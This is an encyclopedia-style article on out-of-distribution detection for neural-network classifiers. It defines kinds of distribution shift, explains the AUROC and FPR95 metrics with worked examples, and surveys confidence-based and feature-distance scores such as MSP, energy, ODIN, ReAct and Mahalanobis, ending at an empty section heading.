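# Out-of-distribution detection for neural networks: methods, evaluation and failure under adversarial shift

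## What counts as out of distribution, and what a detector does

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when a machine-learning model receives an input unlike its training data. Most of the research concerns neural networks that classify images, but the problem also arises with text, speech and sensor readings. A detector gives each input a score, and if the score is too low, the system discards the model's output or hands the input to a person. The usual applications are driving, medicine and aviation, where a confident wrong output can do far more harm than no output.

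*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains why the problem exists with the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs and then shown a photograph of an airplane. The network has one output per class, and its last step turns the two outputs into probabilities that sum to 100%. It has no output for "neither", so it must divide the probability between cat and dog, and the split can be far from even. Training tuned the network to features that separate cats from dogs, such as the shape of the ears. If part of the airplane happens to activate the dog features, the network outputs "dog" with high probability. Training on only those two classes did not require the network to learn how both animals differ from an airplane.

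Fixing this by adding a third class for everything else would require training pictures of everything else, and *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) notes that there can be infinitely many such pictures.

### Kinds of shift

Here, a distribution specifies how often each pair of an input $x$ and a label $y$ occurs. Data are in-distribution (ID) when they come from the same distribution as the training data, and OOD when they come from a different one. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) write the ID condition as $P_{tr}(x,y) = P_{te}(x,y)$, with "tr" for training and "te" for testing, and count any difference between the two as OOD.

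Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, $P_{tr}(x) \neq P_{te}(x)$, but the correct label for any given input stays the same. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, shown to a network whose training dogs sat on grass. Semantic shift introduces classes that the training labels do not include, such as the airplane or a fox. The fox may look more like the training dogs than the dog in the raincoat does, but neither of the two training labels is correct for it.

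Requiring only that the two distributions differ is a weak condition. If the training pictures are half cats and half dogs, but 60% of the pictures in later use show cats, the distributions differ even though no single picture is foreign to the classifier. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition in earlier work and proposed a stricter one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark that compares about forty detection methods. They call a distribution OOD if, for every $\delta$ below 1 and every $\epsilon$ above 0, some region of the space of inputs and labels holds more than a share $\delta$ of the new distribution's probability and less than $\epsilon$ of the training distribution's. Loosely, almost everything the new source produces falls where the old source produces nothing. Pictures of cars meet this definition when the training dataset contains only animals, but the changed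 mix of cats and dogs does not.

Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, object to "difference in distribution" for a different reason. The phrase covers so many situations that people may mistake progress in a few of them for progress on OOD data in general.

Researchers also grade OOD data by how closely they resemble the training data, from near-OOD to far-OOD. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. For a network trained on it, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 as near-OOD, because its photographs show other objects in a similar way, and count digits, textures and scenery as far-OOD. The benchmark's earlier version, *OpenOOD* (2022), defines near-OOD data as having only semantic shift and far-OOD data as also having an obvious covariate shift. Neither rule carries over well to ImageNet, whose usual version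 has 1,000 very mixed classes. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues grouped the OOD datasets by how well existing detectors did on them instead of by meaning, so "near" there partly means "hard for current methods".

### Neighbouring tasks

Several older tasks overlap with OOD detection, and authors sometimes use their names interchangeably. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2021) is the most thorough attempt to distinguish these tasks.

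Anomaly detection treats all normal data as a single class. A system inspecting parts on an assembly line, for example, has to flag scratched parts but does not have to sort the good ones into classes. An OOD detector, by contrast, works alongside a classifier that must still sort normal inputs into classes. Novelty detection is close to anomaly detection, but it looks for new classes to learn from, whereas anomaly detection looks for faults or fraud. Outlier detection has no separate training phase. The method receives the whole dataset at once and picks out the members that do not fit, which is useful for cleaning data.

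Open-set recognition, the task closest to OOD detection, requires a classifier to sort known classes correctly and reject unknown ones. Yang, Zhou and colleagues regard it as the same problem as OOD detection for classifiers, with different conventions. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset by class, for instance treating six handwritten digits as known and four as unknown, while OOD researchers bring in a second dataset. Open-set researchers also discourage training on extra data. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead distinguish the two tasks, reserving open-set recognition for new classes within the same domain and letting OOD detection cover any foreign data.

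Misclassification detection is a different task, which is to catch the classifier's wrong outputs. For example, if the network labels an ordinary, slightly dark photograph of a cat "dog", the input is in-distribution but the label is wrong. Generalisation to shifted data aims to classify an input such as a dog in a raincoat correctly, rather than flag it as a detector would.

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make the model fail. Yang, Zhou and colleagues classify them as covariate shift, which is formally correct because an altered image of a cat still shows a cat. But the alteration is deliberate, and an attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool it too.

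### Hard cases

Suppose one cat picture in ten thousand in a training set shows a hairless cat. Another such picture from the same source is ID under every definition above, although it is rare and a detector may well give it a low score. Li and colleagues note more generally that an outlier can lie in a sparse region of the training distribution without any shift having occurred. A detector receives one picture at a time, with no record of its source, so it would give an identical picture from another collection the same score.

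In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) cite a finding that, in spaces with as many dimensions as an image, even ordinary test images almost never lie between the training images. They conclude that only the training data are indisputably in-distribution.

A cartoon of a cat fits the definition of covariate shift, and Li and colleagues list the change from natural images to cartoons as an example. Researchers disagree about whether a detector should accept such inputs. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) includes accepting known classes in a new style as part of the task, and Zhang and colleagues follow the same rule because a blurry dog is still a dog. Others build detectors to reject these inputs, because accuracy tends to fall on them. But accuracy falls gradually, and there is no point in the images themselves at which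 they clearly become OOD. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 test images, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4.

If an input is OOD when its label is not among the training classes, then whether a photograph of a dog next to an airplane is OOD can depend on which object the label names. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) describe a similar problem they met while building a dataset of new classes for ImageNet classifiers. "Scuba diver" is a training class and "Aqualung", a breathing apparatus, is not, but nearly all the pictures under either label show a diver wearing an Aqualung. They spent twenty hours selecting 637 classes without such ambiguity. This makes the benchmark cleaner, but a detector in use will still receive ambiguous photographs.

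They also describe a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles that is then shown a cat. The cat is a new class according to the training labels. But the network may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case the cat is an unfamiliar example that it can still correctly classify as an animal.

### Why the task decides what to reject

Whether these cases count as out of distribution depends on what the system is for. An app that sorts pet photos can accept a picture of a dog beside an airplane, while a tool that inventories everything in a scene should flag any object it has no class for. Yang, Zhou and colleagues allow for this in one of their definitions, under which a detector should flag inputs that the model cannot, or is not meant to, generalise to. For ordinary image classification, this covers only semantic shift. For medical images it may also include covariate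 shift, because the model should be very conservative and make predictions only for data exactly like its training data.

Guérin and colleagues think a safety monitor should reject inputs based on whether the model gets them wrong, not on where they come from. They call this out-of-model-scope detection. To measure how far this aim differs from OOD detection, they simulated a perfect OOD detector, using their knowledge of which test pictures were OOD, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught. In at least half of the experiments with new classes, it missed more than 7% of the errors, all of them on ID pictures. With covariate shift, it missed a larger share and also rejected many correct predictions. The 7% figure should not be applied to other settings because it depends on the mix of inputs. When fewer of the pictures are OOD, a larger share of the errors are on ID pictures,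 and the detector misses them.

OOD detection is still needed alongside error detection. A system that collects new categories in order to learn them has to separate images of a new category, such as foxes, from misclassified images of a known one, such as dogs, and an error detector flags both. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, propose running several monitors side by side, and work through the example of a camera system that finds the runway during landing. One monitor checks that conditions such as weather and position are within the range the engineers specified. An OOD monitor flags images that satisfy those conditions but still differ from the training images, and a third monitor checks for signs that the model is about to fail.

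### From input to score

A classifier network processes an image in layers. The layer before the last produces a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, which researchers call the features. The last layer combines the features into one number per class, the logits, and a function named softmax turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

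With logits of 4 for cat and 1 for dog, softmax gives cat a probability of about 95%. Logits of −6 and −9 give the same probability, because softmax depends only on the difference between the logits. It discards their overall level, which might have indicated that the picture resembles neither animal.

A detector consists of a score function $s$ and a threshold $\tau$. The score is high for inputs that resemble the training data, and the system accepts $x$ if $s(x) \geq \tau$ and rejects it otherwise. The score can use the network's probabilities, logits or features, or a separate model. Many detectors are post-hoc, meaning that engineers add them to a trained network without retraining it. This fits the goals listed in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026): a detector should be easy to apply to a trained model, need no retraining, and not harm performance on ID data.

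Raising the threshold $\tau$ rejects more OOD inputs but also more ID ones. Since nobody knows in advance which OOD inputs will arrive, a common choice is to set $\tau$ using only ID data, so that 95% of ID inputs pass.

### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers mostly compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because it doesn't require them to agree on a threshold. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold is lowered. The area under it is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, as Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) explain in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

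AUROC can be computed by counting the pairs of one ID and one OOD input in which the ID input scores higher. Suppose four ID inputs score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and four OOD inputs score 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, giving 16 pairs. The ID scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 are each higher than all four OOD scores, which gives 12 pairs. The ID score of 0.4 is higher than only 0.3 and 0.2, which adds 2. The AUROC is therefore 14/16, or 87.5%. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every score would not change the AUROC.

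FPR95 (false positive rate at 95% true positive rate) is the share of OOD inputs a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. With four ID inputs, accepting three is only 75%, so the threshold has to drop to 0.4 to accept the fourth. That also admits the OOD inputs at 0.6 and 0.5, making FPR95 50%. Lower is better. As an example of published gains, the 2017 paper that introduced the detector ODIN reports a reduction from 34.7% to 4.3%.

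FPR95 values from different papers may not be comparable, because papers differ in which inputs they treat as "positives". Zhang and colleagues let high scores mean OOD and treat the OOD inputs as the positives. Reversing the scale in this way doesn't change the AUROC, but FPR95 becomes the share of ID inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the example above, catching all four OOD inputs means also rejecting one ID input, the one at 0.4, so the same detector now has an FPR95 of 25%.

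### How the field began

Statisticians had studied outliers and anomalies for decades before deep learning, and work on classifiers that may abstain also predates it. Researchers took up the question for neural networks partly out of concern for safety. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and colleagues listed robustness to distributional change among five research problems concerning accidents. They were concerned less with poor performance on unfamiliar data than with high confidence in the wrong outputs. Some of them had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings perform very poorly on noisy ones, yet often be sure of their wrong transcriptions. They also imagined a cleaning robot that has never encountered a pet and tries to wash one with soap. They wanted a model that often performs well on the new distribution and that "knows when it is performing badly". They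 also discussed what to do after detection, and noted that asking a human, the natural response, may not be possible when time is short.

Hendrycks and Gimpel published their paper a few months later. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits it with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Hendrycks and Gimpel also set the pattern for later experiments by training on one public dataset and using others as the OOD inputs. They scored each input by its largest softmax probability.

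The top probability was a poor measure of confidence, since a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. It worked much better as a detection score, with an AUROC of 90% on the same noise, because real digits usually scored higher still. Results were weaker when the out-of-distribution data resembled the training data. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles, the score separated newspaper text from tweets with an AUROC of 80%, but the AUROC fell to 61% for weblogs, which are closer to newspaper prose.

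## Confidence: scores computed from a classifier's outputs

Hendrycks and Gimpel's score, the largest softmax probability, needs only the classifier's own output:

$$s(x) = \max_k p_k$$

Later papers use the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability a classifier gives its top class, as their baseline. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute its inflated values to the exponential in softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. Nearly equal probabilities across classes are therefore rare, even for out-of-distribution inputs.

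The case for treating low confidence as a sign of OOD data runs as follows:

1. Training raises the probability of the correct label, so the network is confident on ID inputs.
2. An OOD input lacks the features that support any one class, so the network divides the probability more evenly.
3. Therefore a low top probability indicates an OOD input, and a high one an ID input.

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is useful because it is often high for ID images and low for OOD images. But an ambiguous ID image gets a low probability, and some OOD images get a high one, which is why Li and colleagues object that such detectors address the wrong question. Most later scores were designed to correct one of these two failures.

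### Ambiguous images and the maximum logit

Suppose a network with the classes cat, dog and truck receives a photograph of an animal half hidden behind a sofa. The animal could be a cat or a dog, and the logits are (8, 8, 4). The top probability is just under 50%, so MSP treats the picture as possibly out-of-distribution, even though there is strong evidence that it shows a cat or a dog.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, argue that classifiers often give ImageNet images a low top probability because many of the 1,000 classes look alike and the probability spreads over them. They propose using the largest logit as the score instead, $s(x) = \max_k z_k$. A high logit for a second class lowers the top probability but doesn't change the top logit.

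On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes have little in common, the change barely raised average AUROC, from 90.08% to 90.22%. With Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene, average AUROC rose from 76.0% to 85.8%. That average somewhat overstates the benefit, since three of the five OOD datasets were synthetic and the largest gain, from 72% to 98%, came on computer-generated blobs. On photographs of scenes from other classes, AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%.

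### Energy, and what softmax discards

The energy score combines all the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define a classifier's energy so that familiar inputs should have low values, and use its negative as the score:

$$-E(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

This "log-sum-exp" is a softened maximum. It is never lower than the largest logit and never exceeds it by more than the logarithm of the number of classes, so the two scores often behave alike. Three sets of logits show how they differ from MSP:

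| Logits | Top probability | Maximum logit | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 4, 4) | 0.965 | 8 | 8.04 |
| (5, 1, 1) | 0.965 | 5 | 5.04 |
| (8, 8, 4) | 0.495 | 8 | 8.70 |

Subtracting 3 from each logit in the top row gives the middle row. This leaves the top probability unchanged but lowers the log-sum-exp by exactly 3, so energy retains the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. The bottom row is for the animal behind the sofa, which MSP ranks last and energy ranks first.

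The relation between the scores is exact:

$$\log \max_k p_k = \max_k z_k - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Both terms on the right tend to be higher for ID inputs, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the difference between ID and OOD inputs. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a CIFAR-10 network and a photograph of a house number from the SVHN dataset. The network assigned the photograph to one of its ten classes with a probability of 0.99, compared with 1.0 for an image from CIFAR-10. These MSP scores are nearly equal, but the negative energies were 7.11 for the house number and 11.19 for the CIFAR-10 image.

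Liu and colleagues argue that training makes the level higher for ID inputs. Each training step raises the correct class's logit and lowers the others, and once the correct class has the highest probability, the net effect is to raise the log-sum-exp. They also regard energy as aligned with the probability density of the inputs. Their argument is incomplete because adding 100 to every logit leaves the training loss unchanged, so the loss sets no target for the level, and it contains no term for inputs outside the training data. Experiments are therefore needed to check whether OOD inputs have a lower level.

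Energy scores mostly outperformed softmax confidence in the original tests. Across six OOD datasets, they cut the CIFAR-10 network's average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on SVHN and textures.

The energy score cannot detect an OOD image whose logits are as high as those of an ID image. *CORE* (2026) calls this the blind spot of all logit-based scores and predicts it especially for near-OOD images. How often it occurs can depend on the random seed of a training run. In *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026), the entropy of the predicted probabilities separated SVHN digits from CIFAR-10 images with an average AUROC of 88.4% across several networks trained on CIFAR-10 in the standard way, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Some of these networks gave highly confident labels to digits that resemble none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

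### Generalised entropy

A commercial classifier may return only probabilities, which rules out energy and the maximum logit. MSP uses just one of those probabilities, and Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, use more of them. With the classes sorted from most to least probable, the generalised entropy score is

$$s(x) = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m^{\gamma}\,(1-p_m)^{\gamma}, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

Training favours outputs that put all the probability on one class, so even small departures from that pattern should be informative. A small $\gamma$ magnifies them. For example, suppose two inputs both have a top probability of 0.9. If the remaining 0.1 belongs to a single class, the score at $\gamma = 0.1$ is −1.57. If it is split equally among ten classes, the score is −7.09, while MSP is the same for both inputs. However, random fluctuations in hundreds of tiny probabilities can swamp such a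 sensitive score, so the sum covers only the $M$ most probable classes. Averaged over six ImageNet classifiers, the score improved AUROC by at least 3.5% over the other post-hoc methods tested. It still cannot distinguish the logits (8, 4, 4) from (5, 1, 1), because both give the same probabilities.

### ODIN: temperature and input perturbation

ODIN keeps MSP but changes what goes into it. Its first change is to divide all logits by a temperature $T$, often 1,000, before applying softmax:

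$$S(x;T) = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the top probability depends mainly on the logits closest to the top one. At a high temperature it depends on the average gap between the top logit and all the others. Suppose a dog photograph has logits of 8 for dog, 6 for cat and 0 for car and truck, and an unfamiliar picture has 5 for dog and 1.8 for each of the rest. At $T = 1$ the unfamiliar picture has a slightly higher top probability, 0.891 against 0.880. But the average gap is 6 for the dog photograph and 3.2 for the unfamiliar picture, so at $T = 1000$ the dog photograph has the higher top probability, though both are close to 0.25. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* reports this pattern in real outputs, where the lower logits of ID images are more spread out because dogs, for example, resemble cats but not trucks.

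The other change is to nudge every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big)$$

To a first approximation, the perturbation raises the log score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. That sum tends to be larger for ID images than for OOD images, even when their starting scores are equal, so the perturbation widens the gap between the two groups' scores. Adversarial examples use the same technique to cause an error, whereas here it increases confidence.

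ODIN improved detection much more on far-OOD data than on near-OOD data. For a network trained on 80 of CIFAR-100's classes, it reduced FPR95 from 72.9% to 22.7% on cropped ImageNet pictures, but only from 84.1% to 81.1% on the 20 classes left out of training. The experiments used 1,000 images from each OOD dataset to choose $T$ and $\varepsilon$, which a deployed system could not do. An appendix to the paper suggests that the choice of tuning images matters little. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) nevertheless removed the need for OOD data when choosing $\varepsilon$.

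### ReAct and ASH: changing the features first

The logits are weighted sums of the features, so a few extreme features can produce a high logit on their own. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, found such extremes in an ImageNet network. For ID images, the average activation was nearly the same from one unit to the next. For OOD images it varied widely, and some units had sharp peaks. ReAct therefore cuts every feature $h_i$ off at a ceiling $c$, recomputes the logits and then takes a score, usually energy:

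$$\bar{h}_i = \min(h_i, c)$$

Setting the ceiling $c$ at the 90th percentile of ID activations reduced average FPR95 on four OOD datasets from 58.4% to 31.4%. Classification accuracy dropped from 75.1% to 73.8%, but a system can avoid that loss by classifying accepted images with the unclipped features. With $c$ at the 65th percentile, however, FPR95 was 74.6%, worse than with no clipping.

*Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) introduces ASH, which removes the small activations instead. The ASH-S version sets the lowest 90% of an image's features to zero and multiplies the rest by $e^{s_1/s_2}$, where $s_1$ is the sum of the features before pruning and $s_2$ the sum after it. Another version, ASH-B, replaces all surviving features with a single constant. Neither needs statistics from the training data. On the same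 ImageNet tests, both lowered FPR95 to about 23%, whereas pruning alone lowered it only to 50%. Djurisic and colleagues hypothesize that large networks compute far more detail than classification requires. This is a better explanation of why pruning preserves accuracy than of why it improves detection.

### Confidence far from the training data

ReLU networks, a very common kind of network, can assign confident labels to OOD inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that such inputs exist in almost every direction.

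The theorem concerns networks whose only nonlinear parts are ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, or close relatives such as leaky ReLU and max pooling. These networks divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Now multiply an input $x$ by an ever larger number $\alpha$. From some point on, $\alpha x$ stays in one region for good, and there the logits are

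$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

where the vector $v_k$ and the constant $a_k$ belong to class $k$ in that region. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ pulls ahead of the others in proportion to $\alpha$. If its lead over a single rival grows by 0.3 per unit of $\alpha$, and the constants are equal, its probability is 95% at $\alpha = 10$ and 99.99% at $\alpha = 30$.

For almost every $x$ and every $\epsilon > 0$, there is an $\alpha$ at which some class has a probability of at least $1 - \epsilon$. The theorem requires that no two classes have the same $v_k$ in any region, and Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating this condition. A more serious restriction is that $\alpha$ must be able to grow without limit. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not directly apply to images.

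Temperature scaling does not solve the problem, because at a temperature of 1,000 the softmax reaches the same confidence once $\alpha$ is about 1,000 times larger. Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique working on the classifier's output can identify these inputs. For scores based on softmax, this follows from the proof. For energy and the maximum logit, whether it holds depends on the direction of $x$. If the largest $v_k \cdot x$ is positive, both scores grow without limit as $\alpha$ increases, but if all of them are negative, both fall and the detector rejects the input. The problem also depends on the architecture. Radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on distances to the training points, assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data.

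### Ensembles and two kinds of uncertainty

A probability of 50% for cat and 50% for dog can mean that the picture is ambiguous or that the network has no basis for a decision. The first is aleatoric uncertainty, which is in the data, and the second is epistemic uncertainty, which is about which model is right. More training data would reduce only epistemic uncertainty, which is the kind that should be high for OOD inputs.

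A single network's probabilities do not separate the two. A deep ensemble can, by training several networks independently and comparing their outputs. Let $p^{(i)}$ be the class probabilities from network $i$ of $n$, $\bar{p}$ their average, and $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$ the entropy in bits. Then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H\big(p^{(i)}\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\Big[H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H\big(p^{(i)}\big)\Big]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

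If every network outputs 50% cat and 50% dog, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, and all of it is aleatoric. If half the networks output 100% cat and the other half 100% dog, the average prediction and total uncertainty are the same, but all of the uncertainty is epistemic.

Bayesian methods also average predictions, but they do so over a probability distribution on all possible weights, given the training data, rather than over a handful of networks. This average cannot be computed exactly for large networks. A common approximation runs one network many times, each time with a random part of its units switched off (dropout).

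The epistemic part correctly stays low for the animal behind the sofa if the networks agree that it could be either class. When the networks confidently misclassify an OOD image, the epistemic part detects it only if they choose different classes. Networks with the same architecture and training data may well choose the same class, and then both parts are close to zero. Hein and colleagues, citing an earlier study, write that ensembles and dropout cannot be used for OOD detection. Their theorem does not establish this, because it shows that each network is confident far from the data but not that the networks choose the same class.

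### How the scores rank

Energy outperformed MSP in early experiments, but not in all later ones. In the ReAct experiments of 2021, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had an average AUROC of 86.2% with energy and 82.0% with MSP. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) used the same architecture with a different set of OOD data, and MSP did best, with 84.6% against 84.3% for the maximum logit and 84.0% for energy. MSP scored higher on both near-OOD datasets, while energy scored higher on textures. GEN's advantage over MSP was also modest in *RankOOD* (2025), where GEN averaged an AUROC of 87.5% over three ID datasets and MSP averaged 86.2%.

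The differences are much larger for zero-shot models, which classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), with ImageNet as the ID data, unmodified energy had an AUROC of 41%, which is worse than guessing, while MSP had 78%. With a dataset of bird species instead, energy had 94% and MSP 68%.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compares 22 scores on four ID datasets. Scores based on probabilities, such as MSP and GEN, were best at catching misclassified ID images. On convolutional networks, energy and the maximum logit were strongest for near-OOD data, and feature-based scores did relatively better as the data became less like the ID data. Vision transformers, a newer architecture, did not show this orderly pattern. The paper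 also cites a study of 56 ImageNet networks that differed only in how they were trained, which found that no detector was best for every network.

MSP, the oldest score, can still outperform newer ones on medical images. On three medical datasets, *MARVEL* (2026) reports AUROCs of 85% to 92% for MSP and 68% to 73% for two distance-based scores. These results cover only the paper's own model, which was designed for data with many rare classes. To avoid choosing a single score, Rakotoarivony's *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* combines six scores with two ways of truncating features, and reports that the combination consistently ranks among the top methods.

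On very difficult images, choosing a better score has limited benefit. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that show none of its 1,000 classes, and tested 21 scores on eight classifiers. For six of the eight, the best score was a variant of the Mahalanobis distance, which uses the features instead of the logits. It was only slightly better than the second-best score, and even the best combination of classifier and score had an FPR95 of 64.4%.

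## Distance: scores computed from a network's internal features

A network's features place each image at a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Training tends to group images of the same class together, so an unfamiliar image should land some distance from all the training images. Detectors that measure this distance can use information that never reaches the logits. When the last layer turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits, many changes to the features leave every logit unchanged. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment that used this to distort images until they resembled no training image, while the classifier stayed highly confident.

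Deciding what counts as near is difficult because features vary greatly in some directions and hardly at all in others, while Euclidean distance weights all directions equally.

### The Mahalanobis score

Suppose a network has only two features, and that for cat pictures they have a mean of (0, 0) and variances of 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are at the same Euclidean distance from the mean. But the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5, so (2, 0) is one standard deviation from the mean, as many cat pictures are, while (0, 2) is four. The Mahalanobis distance is measured in these standard deviations, so its square is $2^2/4 = 1$ for the first point and $2^2/0.25 = 16$ for the second.

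Real features are also correlated, so a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ replaces the separate variances. For an image with features $h$ and a class $c$ with mean $\mu_c$, the squared distance is

$$d_c(x) = (h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$$

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, derived a detector from this distance. They model each class's features as a Gaussian cloud with its own mean, but with one covariance for all classes, estimated from the $N$ training images:

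$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(h_i-\mu_c)(h_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

The log density of class $c$ at $h$ is then $-\tfrac{1}{2}d_c(x)$ plus a constant. Because the classes share $\Sigma$, the constant is the same for all of them and can be dropped. The score uses the closest class:

$$s(x) = -\min_c d_c(x)$$

Lee and colleagues use Bayes' rule to motivate modeling the features as Gaussian. Under this model, the probability of each class depends on the distances $d_c$, and every $d_c$ contains the same term $h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$, which cancels. The result is a softmax over linear functions of $h$, the same form as a network's last layer. This makes the Gaussian model plausible but doesn't establish it, since other distributions lead to the same softmax. A distance score can add information because it keeps the cancelled term, which grows as $h$ moves away from all the classes and doesn't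 affect the softmax.

With a CIFAR-10 network and SVHN digits as OOD data, the score on its own had an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 89.9% for MSP and 96.7% for ODIN. Lee and colleagues raised this to 99.1% by making a small ODIN-style change to the pixels and taking a weighted sum of scores from several layers. But Wang and colleagues found that including earlier layers lowered average AUROC on an ImageNet network from 86.6% to 56%, and most later work uses only the last features. Lee and colleagues also used the score to flag adversarial examples, though an attacker who knows about it can evade it.

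### Subtracting what all the classes share

The plain score often fails on near-OOD data. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found out why by splitting the distance into uncorrelated directions:

$$d_c(x) = \sum_i \frac{l_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Here $l_i$ is the offset from the class mean along direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance in that direction. For a CIFAR-100 network shown CIFAR-10 images, only the 120 directions with the largest variance separated the two datasets. In the other directions, ID and OOD images were about equally far from the class mean, but those directions still counted towards the sum. If there are 500 such directions and the features are Gaussian, they add about 500 to every squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 32. That variation makes an increase of 20 in the squared distance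 from the informative directions hard to detect.

Relative Mahalanobis distance fits one more Gaussian, to all the training features regardless of class, and subtracts the distance $d_0$ from it:

$$s(x) = -\min_c \big(d_c(x) - d_0(x)\big)$$

The class Gaussian and the overall Gaussian are nearly identical in the uninformative directions, so their contributions cancel. AUROC rose from 75.0% to 81.1% on the CIFAR task and from 53.1% to 69.0% on a benchmark of genetic sequences. But the plain score was slightly better (94.4% against 93.1%) for a vision transformer that Ren and colleagues had fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. They conjecture that fine-tuning had already removed most of the uninformative features.

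*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) changes the covariance itself, which raised the plain score's average AUROC on near-OOD data from 68.8% to 79.8% in tests with a ResNet-18.

### The length of the features

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, checked whether features fit the Gaussian model. In a space with many dimensions, Gaussian feature vectors from one class should all have nearly the same length (distance from the origin). In SwinV2-B, a strong ImageNet transformer, the lengths varied far more, both within and between classes. Longer vectors got larger Mahalanobis distances whether the image was ID or OOD, so OOD images with short vectors scored as ID. The score can even accept a plain black image, because an image with so little variation activates the network weakly and produces a short vector.

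Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length, $h/\lVert h\rVert$, both before estimating the means and covariance and at test time. For SwinV2-B, this lowered FPR95 from 58.2% to 31.3% on NINCO, an OOD dataset whose makers removed ID images. The plain Mahalanobis score failed on 10 of 17 kinds of synthetic noise, while the normalised score failed on none.

Normalisation improved the score on 41 of 44 ImageNet models. Two of the three exceptions were transformers whose training had already produced features of nearly equal length, and normalising them discarded some useful information. FPR95 rose from 21.0% to 23.9% on one of these two. A compromise is to adjust the lengths without making them all equal. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) describes a way to choose the amount of adjustment from ID data alone, and this method beat fixed normalisation in most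 settings.

### Nearest neighbours

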